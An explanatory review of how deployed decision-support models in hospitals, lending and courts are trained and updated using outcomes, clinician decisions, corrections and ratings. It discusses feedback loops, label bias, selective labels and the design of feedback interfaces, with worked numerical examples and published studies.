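# Training deployed decision-support models on human feedback in high-stakes domains

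## The models, the feedback and the loop between them

A decision-support model is a computer model that gives a score, an alert or a recommendation to a person, who then makes the decision. Hospitals use such models to spot patients whose condition is about to worsen. Lenders use them to estimate who will repay, courts use them to estimate who will fail to appear for trial, and child-protection agencies use them to rank incoming reports. Developers usually build such a model by collecting records of past cases, adding to each record the answer the model should give (its label), and training the model to predict the label from the rest of the record.

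Predictive models are now routine in American hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals had them built into their electronic health records in 2024. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) shows that the most common predictive use in 2025 was forecasting how inpatients would fare, which 70% of hospitals reported.

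A model fitted once to old records becomes less accurate as patients, equipment and treatments change, and the people who use it notice mistakes that its developers did not foresee. Both are good reasons to train it further after release, on feedback from its use. The term "human feedback" is familiar from chatbots, which companies train on people's preferences between answers. In a hospital or a bank it also covers what happened to the case afterwards, what the professional decided and what an expert thinks the output should have been, as well as whether the user liked it. These kinds of feedback are far from interchangeable, and all of them come from a setting that the model has already influenced.

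A wrong decision in a high-stakes domain does serious harm and is hard to undo: a patient dies on the ward, or a defendant loses a job while in custody. The mistake also often comes to light late or never, which makes it harder to train a model. *Applications of continual learning machine learning in clinical practice* (Lee and Lee, 2020) gives the contrasting example of Netflix and Amazon, whose recommender systems gather new labels as soon as people interact with them. A lender who rejects an applicant gets no such label, because there is no loan to repay or default on (the problem of selective labels).

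### A hospital alarm in numbers

Take an invented hospital that admits 10,000 patients a year. Of these, 800 deteriorate, meaning that they die or move to intensive care. A model turns each patient's vital signs and laboratory results into a risk score, and when the score passes a set value, the threshold, a nurse gets an alert. Counting each admission once, a year looks like this:

| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
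|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 560 | 920 | 1,480 |
| No alert | 240 | 8,280 | 8,520 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

The alarm flags 560 of the 800 true cases, a sensitivity of 70%. It also flags 920 of the 9,200 non-cases, a false positive rate of 10%. A nurse on the ward experiences these rates only indirectly, through the 38% of alerts that are right (560 out of 1,480), the 62% that are wrong, and the 240 patients who deteriorate without an alert.

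How can a 10% false positive rate go with alerts that are mostly wrong? The healthy group is more than eleven times the size of the other one, so a tenth of it is a lot of people. If $s$ is the sensitivity, $f$ the false positive rate and $p$ the share of admissions that deteriorate, the share of alerts that are right is

$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}.$$

With $p$ at 8%, this comes to 38%. At a hospital where only 2% of patients deteriorate, it falls to 12.5% for the same alarm, with $s$ and $f$ unchanged. The staff there would reasonably call it a worse alarm, although it tells the two groups apart equally well.

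Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* tested a machine-learning score for deterioration at two thresholds. At the lower threshold, sensitivity was 51.8% and 9.0% of positive results were right; at the higher one, sensitivity fell to 38.6% and 14.2% of positive results were right. These figures look worse than the invented alarm's, probably in part because the study's main analysis counted individual scores, many per patient, while the table above counts admissions. Which threshold is better depends on how many wrong alerts the nurses can answer and how much harm results from missing a patient.

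Because thresholds vary, researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve), which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. On past records, eCARTv5 had an AUC of 0.834, compared with 0.766 for NEWS, a simple score that staff can work out by hand.

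The AUC depends only on the ranking, though. If every risk score is halved, the AUC stays the same, but a patient with a true risk of 20% now gets a score of 10%. The scores have lost their calibration, which is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among patients with a score of 20%, about 20 in 100 should deteriorate. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) shows why this matters with two imaginary models. One has an AUC of 0.78 and good calibration, and the other has an AUC of 0.9 but adds ten percentage points to the risk of everyone at low risk. If doctors intervene above 10%, the model with the higher AUC would lead them to treat a patient whose true risk is 0.1%, because it gives that patient a score of 10.1%.

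Neither measure captures how early a model gives its warning. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, a comparison over 362,926 patient encounters, found that at the high-risk threshold the median warning time was 1 hour for EDI, an AI score, compared with 8 hours for NEWS and 11 hours for an eCART model. NEWS also identified deterioration better than EDI and another AI score, so a hospital cannot assume that a more elaborate model is better.

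### Once round the cycle

The invented hospital starts with several years of records, in which each admission is labeled "deteriorated" or "did not". Developers fit the first model to these records, choose a threshold and put the alarm into use. When a patient's score passes the threshold, an alert appears on a nurse's screen, and she calls a doctor or dismisses it. The patient gets antibiotics, closer observation, an early transfer, or nothing new. Days later, the patient has gone home, is in intensive care, or has died. The nurse may also have clicked a thumbs-down, and a doctor reviewing the case may have noted that the alert should have come six hours sooner. The hospital stores all of this in its databases, and at some point the developers use it to change the model, perhaps by adjusting the scores slightly or refitting the whole model. They then deploy the new version, and the cycle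 repeats.

Developers train the first model on records from a hospital without an alarm, and its successor on records from a hospital where staff have been acting on one. This creates a feedback loop, in which the model's outputs change the data that developers later use to train or test it. The loop can hide the model's errors or make its successes look like errors. A patient whom nobody checked because no alert came may never get the diagnosis that would reveal the miss, so the records seem to confirm that no alert was needed. When staff act on an alert and prevent the harm, the alert goes into the records as a false alarm.

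How tight the loop is depends on the model's purpose, and Lee and Lee distinguish three cases. A diagnostic model can learn from new scans that experts grade by hand, which is slow but separate from the patient's care. A model that predicts, say, death within three months can learn from what has happened by then, and the outcomes remain a fair test as long as nobody changes treatment because of the prediction. In the third case, the model's advice guides treatment. A faulty version may then harm patients while it is still changing, the result of each decision arrives late, and there is no separate data for testing safety because the model has influenced all of it. The hospital alarm belongs to the third case from its first day, since it is useful only if people act on its alerts.

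### Four signals

Outcomes are the signal closest to what the hospital cares about. They arrive within days for the alarm but can take years for a mortgage. Outcomes don't show how the patient would have fared if the nurse had acted differently. They are also less objective than they look, because some of them, unlike death, depend on staff decisions. An alert can prompt staff to transfer a patient to intensive care, for example, so part of the alarm's outcome data is a human reaction to the alarm.

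Decisions come within minutes, at no extra cost, and for nearly every alert. They record what a person did, which is weak evidence of what was right. When the nurse dismisses an alert (an override), she may think the patient is fine, or she may know that the patient is very ill and already has a doctor at the bedside. In the second case, the alert was correct but useless. Acceptance is no easier to interpret, because people tend to go along with a machine's output without checking it enough (automation bias). *Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* (2026), a review of feedback after deployment, adds that override behaviour is inconsistent between users, and even for the same user at different times.

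A correction is an expert's statement of what the output should have been, and it is the most useful kind of feedback per item for training. On PACS-AI, an open platform that six Canadian hospitals have installed to run imaging models, doctors can redraw the outline that a model has put around a lesion or an organ. Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform*, call such edits more informative than an agree-or-disagree flag and note that developers can reuse them for retraining. Corrections take expert time, so they arrive only as fast as someone can be found to make them. They suit outlining a tumour, whose true edge a radiologist can point to, better than predicting risk, because nobody can look at a patient and state that the correct risk was 23%. Doctors also can't object to an alert that never appeared, so they could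 not correct the alarm for the 240 patients it missed.

Ratings are the easiest feedback to collect and the least informative. In the mammography study *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, radiologists had one button for agreeing with the AI's outputs and another for disagreeing, and the results went to the developer. The developer could not tell from a "disagree" alone whether the software had missed a cancer or marked healthy tissue.

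The ratings from PACS-AI show how much an approval rate can leave out. Over 13 weeks at the Montreal Heart Institute, clinicians gave 638 ratings, of which 78.1% were positive. They chose a reason for each of the 140 negative ratings. The most common was a missed finding (41), but 24 were for unclear or wordy text and 14 for slowness, so more than a quarter were for reasons not necessarily related to whether the output was correct. The ratings covered only 14.9% of the reports. Approval across all reports would have been about 12% if clinicians would have disliked every unrated report, and about 97% if they would have liked every one. Neither extreme is plausible, but the rated reports are not a random sample. Kadoury and colleagues observe that clinicians look at flagged and disputed cases more often than at ones where everyone agrees, and they warn against treating agreement rates as unbiased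 estimates of accuracy.

### How often anyone updates a deployed model

The published record suggests that few deployed models are updated, despite this much feedback. Saelmans and colleagues searched papers from 2010 to the start of 2024 for models in clinical use that predict patients' future outcomes, and found 56. Developers had updated seven of them, or 13%. They recalibrated four to bring the scores back into line with observed frequencies and removed predictors from two, and the paper on the last gave no method. All seven come from four publications, which report how long the update took to arrive for only one model (two years).

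The true share is probably higher, since a hospital team that recalibrates a model has little reason to write a paper about it. That is not very reassuring, because the developers had assessed calibration for only 32% of the 56 models. The rest had no published baseline for judging whether their calibration had worsened.

Planning for updates also appears limited. *A scoping review of AI/ML algorithm updating practices for model continuity* (Otokiti, Shi and colleagues, 2025) covered about 390 clinical AI studies from 2020 and 2021, of which 9% mentioned any plan or method for updating. Only 2% of the models had reached production, so the figure mostly describes research practice. Most manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices do without a change plan, a document that sets out in advance which updates they may make and how they will test them, according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization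 among AI-enabled devices*.

Monitoring is much more common. In the survey that Chang and colleagues analysed, 79% of hospitals with predictive models evaluated or monitored them after deployment, and 58% did so for all or most of their models. But a hospital can monitor a model for years without changing it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes evidence and guidance on updating models as scarce, and warns that frequent updates can introduce new biases if nobody evaluates them carefully.

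Research on systems in live use is sparse too. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) screened 628 records and kept 18 empirical studies of clinical AI after the development stage. Radiology and rich countries were heavily represented among the 18, and only some of the studies followed a system in live use. An earlier survey of 25 reviews by much of the same team, *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (2026), found near-universal advice to monitor deployed systems but very little mature evidence from systems in routine care.

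*Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* found 15 eligible studies on feedback among 3,012 distinct records. In ten of them, clinicians could review or override an output, but the model did not learn from their feedback. The other five used the feedback for retraining, though two of these are marginal cases. CLARUS is a prototype that its developers tested on synthetic data and a kidney-cancer dataset, and the clinicians in a study of a COVID-19 model gave their input while the model was still in development. The search relied on phrases such as "human in the loop" and "explainable AI", so it may have missed similar work that hospital statisticians call recalibration.

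## Training the first model on historical records

Published updates of clinical models are rare, so a mistake in the first version can last a long time. Mistakes about the label are the hardest to catch. A poor fitting method produces a low AUC on the test cases, which somebody notices, but a model trained on a poor label can score very well because the test cases have the same poor label.

### From the decision to the threshold

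The first thing to write down is the decision. "Predict deterioration" is too vague for the invented hospital's alarm. "Should the nurse call a doctor to this patient now?" settles who acts, when, and on which patients. Collins, Chester-Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology*, ask developers to work this out with clinicians and patients at the outset, and to check whether a usable model already exists. (For breast cancer decisions alone there are more than 900.)

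The hospital then chooses death or transfer to intensive care as the label. It also has to set a time window, such as the next 24 hours. A one-hour window would leave no time to act, and a one-month window would cause alerts for illnesses that have not begun.

The moment of prediction has to be just as definite. If the alarm scores a patient at 9:00, developers may use only the features that the computer system held at 9:00. Training on features from after the prediction is called feature leakage. A discharge diagnosis is an obvious example, but a blood test can leak too, because the database may file the result under 8:00, when the sample was drawn, even though the result reached the ward at 10:00. A model with leaked features does very well on old records and badly on the ward, where those features don't exist yet. Some features cause trouble even though they arrive in time. An order for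 a sepsis test at 8:50 is a strong predictor because a doctor already suspects sepsis, so an alarm that relies on it will mostly go off for patients a doctor is already worried about.

Next, developers set aside the test cases. A purely random split could put records from the same patient in both the training and test sets, which makes the test too easy. It is better to keep all of a patient's records in one set and to split by time, for example by training on 2019 to 2022 and testing on 2023, since the model will only be used on later patients. A developer who wants to sell the model elsewhere also needs to split by site. When the data come from several hospitals, Collins and colleagues recommend leaving out one at a time, fitting the model on the rest and testing it on the one left out. The spread of results gives some idea of how the model might perform at a hospital that contributed no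 data.

Fitting the model is the step with the most software available and probably the fewest pitfalls. However, Collins and colleagues warn against deleting healthy cases or duplicating sick ones to make the two groups similar in size, which developers often do when the outcome is rare. If the hospital did this, its model would learn from data in which about half of patients deteriorate, when the true share is 8%, and its risk scores would be far too high.

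That matters because the threshold depends on the scores being real probabilities. Let $c_M$ be the cost of missing a patient who deteriorates and $c_A$ the cost of a needless alert. For a patient with risk $r$, an alert is worthwhile when $r\,c_M > (1-r)\,c_A$, so the threshold is

$$t = \frac{c_A}{c_A + c_M}.$$

If the staff judge a miss to be nine times as bad as a needless alert, the alarm should go off at a risk of 10%. The same ratio is used to calculate net benefit, a measure of whether the alarm is worth having, which Collins and colleagues recommend alongside the AUC and calibration. Net benefit is the number of true alerts minus the number of false alerts weighted by $t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is the risk threshold; here the weight is one ninth. For the invented alarm this is 560 − 920/9, or about 458, as good as finding 458 patients with no false alerts. Alerting for everybody would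 score 800 − 9,200/9, or about −222, which is worse than having no alarm. The calculation assumes that the tenth false alert of a shift is no worse than the first, but nurses would probably find it worse.

### A label that measures something else

Records often omit the outcome that matters, so developers use a proxy, a recorded quantity that usually correlates with it. The best-documented failure of a proxy is in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which examined a commercial model that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The model used a year of insurance claims, without the patient's race, to predict medical costs in the following year. At the hospital studied, patients scoring above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and those between the 55th and 97th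 were referred to their own doctor for consideration.

The model predicted cost adequately but was a much worse measure of need. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, and at any given score Black patients also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function. The health system spends $1,801 less a year on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of conditions, so a model that predicts cost accurately will rank Black patients too low. The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%.

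To isolate the effect of the label, they trained three new models in the same way and changed only what each had to predict. The table shows the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each model.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
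| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Any of these labels would be easy to defend. The shares of cost and illness that they capture differ by four or five percentage points, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from one label to another. The doctors' discretion did not make up for the label. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Drawing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

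The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its national dataset of 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Part of that improvement is to be expected, because the new label includes health and the bias was measured by counting illnesses. Diagnosed illnesses are also an imperfect measure of need, since a patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. Still, this was a simple fix for a large error, because it changed only the label and left the features and training process as they were.

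A biased label also makes it risky to give a model every available feature. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) disputes the assumption behind this habit, that useless features do no harm. Suppose a court wants to predict crime but has only arrests as a label. A defendant's neighbourhood predicts arrest partly because police patrol some streets more than others. Adding neighbourhood to the model improves its predictions of arrests but may worsen its predictions of crime.

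### Old decisions and treated patients

Some labels are earlier decisions. If a child-protection agency trains a model on which children its caseworkers removed from home, the model learns to predict the caseworkers' decisions, including the mistaken ones. Those mistakes may not cancel out, and the model would repeat any that are systematic. Courthouse News, in *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, reports Ashesh Rambachan's estimate that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes when they predict misconduct before trial.

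A diagnosis enters the records only if somebody looked for the disease. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* simulates a disease whose severe cases doctors diagnose more readily than its mild ones. The resulting records make the disease seem rarer and more uniform than it is. If doctors are also quicker to diagnose one group of patients than another, the gap in diagnoses can be mistaken for a difference in how often the groups fall ill. Developers make this worse when they count untested patients as healthy, because the model then learns to rate people whom doctors seldom test as low risk.

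Death is an objective outcome, but treatment affects it. Hospitals used early warning scores long before they had machine learning. When such a score brings a doctor to the bedside and the patient recovers, the records show alarming vital signs followed by a good outcome, and a model trained on them learns to underestimate the danger of those vital signs. Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *The early warning paradox* with data from King's College Hospital in London. They tested how well haemoglobin and age each predicted death within 24 hours when used alone. Haemoglobin did no better than chance, and age did far better. Yet a doctor called about an anaemic patient shouldn't go to the oldest patient on the ward instead, because low haemoglobin can be a sign of a haemorrhage, which doctors can treat, while nobody can treat age.

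The experiment is deliberately crude and cannot rule out that haemoglobin is just a poor guide to the next 24 hours, with or without treatment. Still, the mechanism is convincing. A model that learns from treated patients will tend to pick out those who deteriorate even with treatment. This happens again, more strongly, once the hospital's own model is prompting the treatment. Transfer to intensive care, the other half of the invented hospital's label, has a related fault. As Ellis and colleagues point out, if doctors never send some group of patients there, a model may learn that exclusion and perpetuate it.

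### Outcomes that nobody sees

Selective labels are a problem for courts as well as lenders. Just as a lender has no outcomes for the applicants it refuses, no one observes whether a detained defendant would have come to court or reoffended if released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes the problem precisely. The court wants to know $P(Y=1 \mid X)$, the chance that a defendant with file $X$ will, say, fail to appear. But a model trained on released defendants estimates $P(Y=1 \mid X, D=1)$, the chance that a defendant with file $X$ will fail to appear given that a judge chose to release them.

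In a hypothetical group of 1,000 defendants with identical files, judges release 600, of whom 60 fail to appear, so the model learns a risk of 10%. If 30% of the 400 jailed defendants would have failed to appear, the true risk for that file is 18%. The two groups can differ despite their identical files because judges see things that are not in the file, such as a relative in court who vouches for the defendant. Statisticians call such labels "missing not at random". If the judges had relied on the file alone, the two groups would be alike on average and the 10% would be right. According to *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), ignoring what the judge saw distorts both the predictions and the evaluation meant to detect their errors.

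*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes how a defendant who can't raise the bail a judge sets may stay in jail. Whether the label exists then depends partly on the defendant's savings, which may not be in the file either.

### What lenient judges reveal

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues used differences between judges to recover some of the missing information, a method called contraction. If a court assigns cases at random, the defendants a strict judge jails have counterparts among those a lenient judge released. Suppose Judge A releases 90 of 100 defendants, of whom 15 fail to appear, and Judge B releases 70 of 100, of whom 9 fail to appear. To compare a model with Judge B, researchers rank Judge A's 90 released defendants by the model's risk score and count the 20 riskiest as jailed. That leaves 70, as many as Judge B released, and the court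 knows whether each of them appeared. If only 7 failed to appear, the model did better than Judge B at the same release rate. Chen, Li and Mao (2023) recount in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* that studies using contraction found that algorithms could outperform some judges.

Contraction assumes that the judges see similar defendants and differ in strictness. It somewhat overstates the model's performance, because the model benefits from Judge A having already jailed ten people, perhaps for reasons that are not on file. It also cannot test a policy more lenient than Judge A's.

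Chen and colleagues use the same differences to train a model rather than to test one. They treat the assignment of judges as an instrumental variable, something that shifts the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. If $D$ is release, $Y$ failure to appear and $Z$ the judge, the risk for defendants with file $x$ is, under certain conditions,

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(DY, Z \mid X=x)}{\mathrm{Cov}(D, Z \mid X=x)}.$$

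With two judges, this is the extra failures divided by the extra releases. If all the defendants above had the same file, it would be (15 − 9)/(90 − 70), or 30%.

That answer must be wrong, though, because Judge A's cases alone put the overall risk between 15% (if all ten jailed defendants would have appeared) and 25% (if none would have). The 30% is the risk of the borderline defendants whom Judge A releases and Judge B jails, assuming Judge B also jails everyone Judge A jails, and they are riskier than average. The formula gives the overall risk only if the unrecorded facts that make a defendant risky are unrelated to how much the judges differ over him. Chen and colleagues consider this assumption too strong to rely on. They also derive bounds, like the 15% to 25% here, and train a classifier to do as well as possible in the worst case the bounds allow.

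Other papers have reached similar conclusions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), which compares algorithms with human decisions, obtains only partial answers when the judge sees information missing from the data. Its exact answer requires that labels be missing at random and that every kind of case have some chance of being labeled. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) instead includes in its estimate an unrecorded factor that affects both the judge's decision and whether the defendant appears in court.

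Comparing judges doesn't help with defendants who are legally ineligible for bail, since even the most lenient judge has to jail them. For cases on which experts consistently agree, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes using their agreement to fill in the missing label. This takes little work, but it produces a wrong label when the experts share a mistake.

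### Buying the missing labels

The direct remedy is to approve a small share of cases at random and record the outcomes. Kreditech, a German lender, did this with consumer micro-loans. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) uses its records of 39,579 accepted applications, 18,047 rejected ones and 1,967 loans granted without any scoring. Borrowers in the unscored group defaulted 1.7 times as often as accepted borrowers. If the unscored group was a fair sample of all applicants, those whom scoring would have rejected must have defaulted about 3.2 times as often as accepted borrowers. If 10% of accepted borrowers default, for example, then about two thirds of rejected applicants would have repaid, which no analysis of accepted loans alone could establish. At that rate, the experiment led to about 138 more defaults than the same number of accepted loans would have.

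Few lenders have such a sample. They usually resort to reject inference, guessing labels for refused applicants and adding them to the training data. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) checked this approach against randomly approved loans and found that it had only modest potential to improve a model. They also found that testing these methods on previously accepted clients gives misleading results. Correcting the evaluation helped more than correcting the training. Profit rose by about 8% when they used their corrected performance estimates to choose how many applicants to accept.

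A bank can cap its losses by keeping the random loans small. A court can't limit the harm this way, because it would have to release some defendants it believes to be dangerous, and a mistake would hurt strangers. Randomizing only borderline decisions is easier to accept, but it yields no labels for cases far from the border. The hospital is in the best position because it can order an extra check for a small random share of patients without an alert, which takes some nursing time.

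### Predicting the outcome under a stated treatment

A bail model at least has a clear target, the chance that a defendant fails to appear *if released*. The alarm's target is less clear, because its labels train it to predict the chance of deterioration under whatever mix of treatments similar patients received in the past. The nurse wants to know what will happen if nobody intervenes, and how much better the patient would do if a doctor came now. Estimating the outcome under a specified treatment is called prediction under intervention, written $P(Y=1 \mid X=x, do(A=a))$, the risk if everyone with features $x$ received treatment $a$.

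Adding a column for treatment to an ordinary model isn't enough to estimate the treatment's effect. Suppose 6% of anaemic patients who receive a transfusion die, against 2% of those who don't. Transfusion would look deadly because doctors give it to patients who are bleeding. Ellis and colleagues raise this problem for their haemoglobin example, and add that it gets worse when patients receive several treatments at once.

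To do better, developers need dated records of each treatment and of everything that influenced the choice. The treatment has to be specific, because an entry like "a doctor comes" could cover many different treatments. Comparable patients must also have received different treatments. If every patient with very low blood pressure gets fluids, developers cannot learn from the records what happens without them. They also cannot confirm from the data that the records include everything the doctors took into account. A randomised trial avoids this problem because chance decides who gets the treatment.

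An ordinary risk model is often enough. It suits diagnosis, where the condition is already present and later treatment cannot change the answer. It also suits choosing whom to help if the people at highest risk benefit most, because ranking by risk is then the same as ranking by benefit. The health systems that Obermeyer and colleagues describe rely on this assumption. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) argues that good treatment decisions do not require accurate estimates of the treatment's effect, because a model only has to identify correctly whom to treat. The paper encourages firms to run randomised experiments on treatment policies, including policies based on non-causal models.

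For a deterioration alarm, the assumption is doubtful at the top of the scale, where some patients are dying and no treatment will save them. More treatment is also not always better. Ellis and colleagues cite two randomised trials of alerts for acute kidney injury. In both, the alerts changed what doctors did but did not improve patients' outcomes. In one, mortality at non-teaching hospitals was 15.6% with the alerts and 8.6% without. The invented hospital can reasonably start with an ordinary risk model, but it should describe the score as the risk under the care it gave in those years, and record the time of every treatment from the first day.

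## Collecting feedback through the interface

Once the alarm is running, the hospital can ask its staff for feedback on the alerts. The easiest way is to put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on each alert. This collects opinions only from the few people who choose to click, only about alerts, and only after they have seen the model's output. Statistical methods can do little to correct such data afterwards, so the hospital needs to plan the feedback form before switching it on.

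### Designing the question

The nurse who gets the alert knows the patient and can respond within minutes, but she is busy and doesn't yet know the outcome. A doctor who reads the chart a week later has more time, but knowing the outcome makes the warning signs look more obvious than they were. Seniority may matter too. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) observed 16 clinicians using a tool that predicts risks for kidney patients and pregnant women. Senior clinicians examined the data to challenge the tool's reasoning, while juniors mostly used the tool's reasoning to organise their own. The study is small, but if the pattern is general, a junior clinician's agreement is weaker evidence than a senior's that an output was right.

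The meaning of an answer depends on when the interface asks the question. Asking "Does this patient need a doctor now?" gets an independent opinion only if the person hasn't seen the model's score, while "Was this alert useful?" makes sense only after they have seen the alert. A nurse can't give her opinion before an alert she isn't expecting, so independent opinions about alerts mostly have to come from someone else.

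Interfaces can collect feedback in several forms. A button takes a second to press but doesn't record the reason for the answer. Reason codes such as "already treated" or "wrong patient" are nearly as quick, but cover only the reasons the designers thought of. Free text captures the rest, though somebody has to read it. A corrected value works for things experts can know, such as when somebody should have called them. Asking experts how sure they are separates firm answers from guesses, which helps later when two reviewers disagree.

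The answer is of little use without a record of the circumstances, and most of these details are hard to reconstruct later.

| Stored with each answer | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model version | Complaints about the old version count against the new one |
| Score shown and threshold | A near miss looks the same as a gross error |
| Inputs the model used | Developers can't tell a bad model from a bad blood-pressure reading |
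| Times of the output and the answer | Hindsight looks like foresight |
| User's role | An alert sent to the wrong person looks like a wrong alert |
| Whether the user had seen the output | Agreement looks like independent confirmation |
| How the case was chosen, and with what probability | Nobody can scale the sample up to all patients |

### Faces and comments on 47 million alerts

Two large American health organisations, Mass General Brigham in Boston and Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, added smiling, neutral and frowning faces to their alerts. Clicking a face opened a comment window and automatically attached the details of the case. The organisations also collected what staff typed when they overrode an alert. *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) reports the results over 30 months, although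 the dates it gives, January 2019 to June 2022, cover 41 months.

| | Mass General Brigham | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts shown | 21,334,937 | 26,127,233 |
| Override comments | 393,444 | 229,826 |
| Comments through the faces | 2,033 | 606 |
| Negative share of face ratings | 58.8% | 80.3% |

Staff in Boston left about one comment through the face icons for every 10,500 alerts, and staff in Nashville left one for every 43,000. Override comments were far more common, probably because the comment box was already on screen when someone dismissed an alert. But most override comments were notes about the patient, and a higher share of the comments left through the face icons called for a repair. Face ratings without a comment were useless because the teams couldn't tell what had annoyed the user.

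The researchers sorted a random sample of 200 comments. In 19%, the user objected that the alert should not have appeared, for example because the laboratory result was normal. Another 12% concerned facts that the computer could not read, such as a colleague's spoken permission. In 14% the alert had gone to the wrong person, in 22% the user gave a reason for making an exception for the patient, and only 5% expressed appreciation.

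The feedback led to several repairs. A developer had loosened the rule for a drug-interaction alert so that it appeared for every adult, just to take a screenshot, and this version went live by accident. Staff began sending frowning faces within minutes of the clinics opening. The team fixed the rule within four hours, by which time the alert had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters; it now appears in about 1.5 a day. Another alert warned that a heart patient had not received a beta blocker before surgery. After one comment that the patient had already had one, the team found that carvedilol was missing from the alert's list of beta blockers, and adding it cut the alerts by 97%. The organisation also switched off an alert about missing team assignments at a small hospital that doesn't assign patients to teams. When staff complained that patients with sepsis alerts weren't septic, the team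 added text showing which signs had triggered the alert. This did not reduce the number of alerts, but clinicians seemed to like the new version better.

All of these alerts followed hand-written rules, and the study left out predictive models because they had no equivalent feedback tool yet. A person can correct a rule after one good comment, but a trained model usually has no single line to correct, so it needs many labelled cases. The study is therefore good evidence that comments reveal faults, but it provides little evidence about whether they can train a model.

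Reading the comments takes substantial staff time. The Boston team spent about an hour on override comments every working day, plus up to half an hour looking into individual cases. Some users typed their passwords into the box, so the team had to add a filter. Others wrote clinical messages, such as that a patient's implant was safe for an MRI scan, apparently assuming that the scanning staff would see them. Because the scanning staff would not see these messages, a feedback box should state clearly who reads it.

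Vanderbilt later tried to reduce how much of this feedback people had to read. Its staff wrote 85,886 comments in a year. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-4 summarise the comments on eight alerts. Five experts rated its summaries about as clear and accurate as those of two physicians, and more complete (3.4 against 2.7 out of 5). With a completeness score of 3.4, the summaries could still omit a rare but important complaint like the carvedilol comment.

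Newer tools also collect more detail with each rating. A Brussels hospital that built a language-model assistant into its health records lets clinicians rate a response, choose a reason such as "omission" or "factual error", and add a comment. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025) published all 47 ratings from the pilot in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, and two of them show why the comment matters. One physician gave a thumbs-up but complained that the assistant had left out the measurements of an eye operation. Another ticked "hallucination" for a statement that palliative care was under consideration, but commented that it was true and nobody had written it down.

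### Few people answer

In that pilot, 28 volunteer physicians rated 5.8% of the assistant's responses. The share fell below 1% when the hospital opened the tool to everybody. Griot and colleagues suggest that volunteers are keener than ordinary users, and that busy clinicians have no reason to rate an answer that was good enough. Organised evaluations can collect ratings on a much larger share of responses than daily use does. In *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, users rated 42.5% of responses from a set of rheumatology chatbots, and 92.9% of those ratings were positive.

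The direction of the bias is hard to predict. The faces in Boston and Nashville attracted mostly unhappy users. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* surveyed users of software that drafts notes from conversations. It got replies from 22.1% and warns that these may have been the more enthusiastic users. No standard correction can work for bias in both directions.

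Trends in voluntary feedback are also unreliable. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) reports that error reports made up 78.6% of feedback in September and 30.0% in December, after developers had fixed several faults users had reported. The fixes may well explain the drop, but the share would also fall if frustrated users stopped giving feedback. The analysis also covers only 107 entries.

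The remedy is to pick cases at random and give named people time to review them. A random sample of 400 alerts gives the share of useful ones to within about five percentage points, regardless of the total number of alerts, which even thousands of voluntary clicks can't guarantee. If reviewers skip the long or awkward charts, the bias returns, so someone must follow up on the missing reviews. Voluntary comments are still useful for catching sudden faults like the screenshot rule, which a monthly sample would have revealed weeks late.

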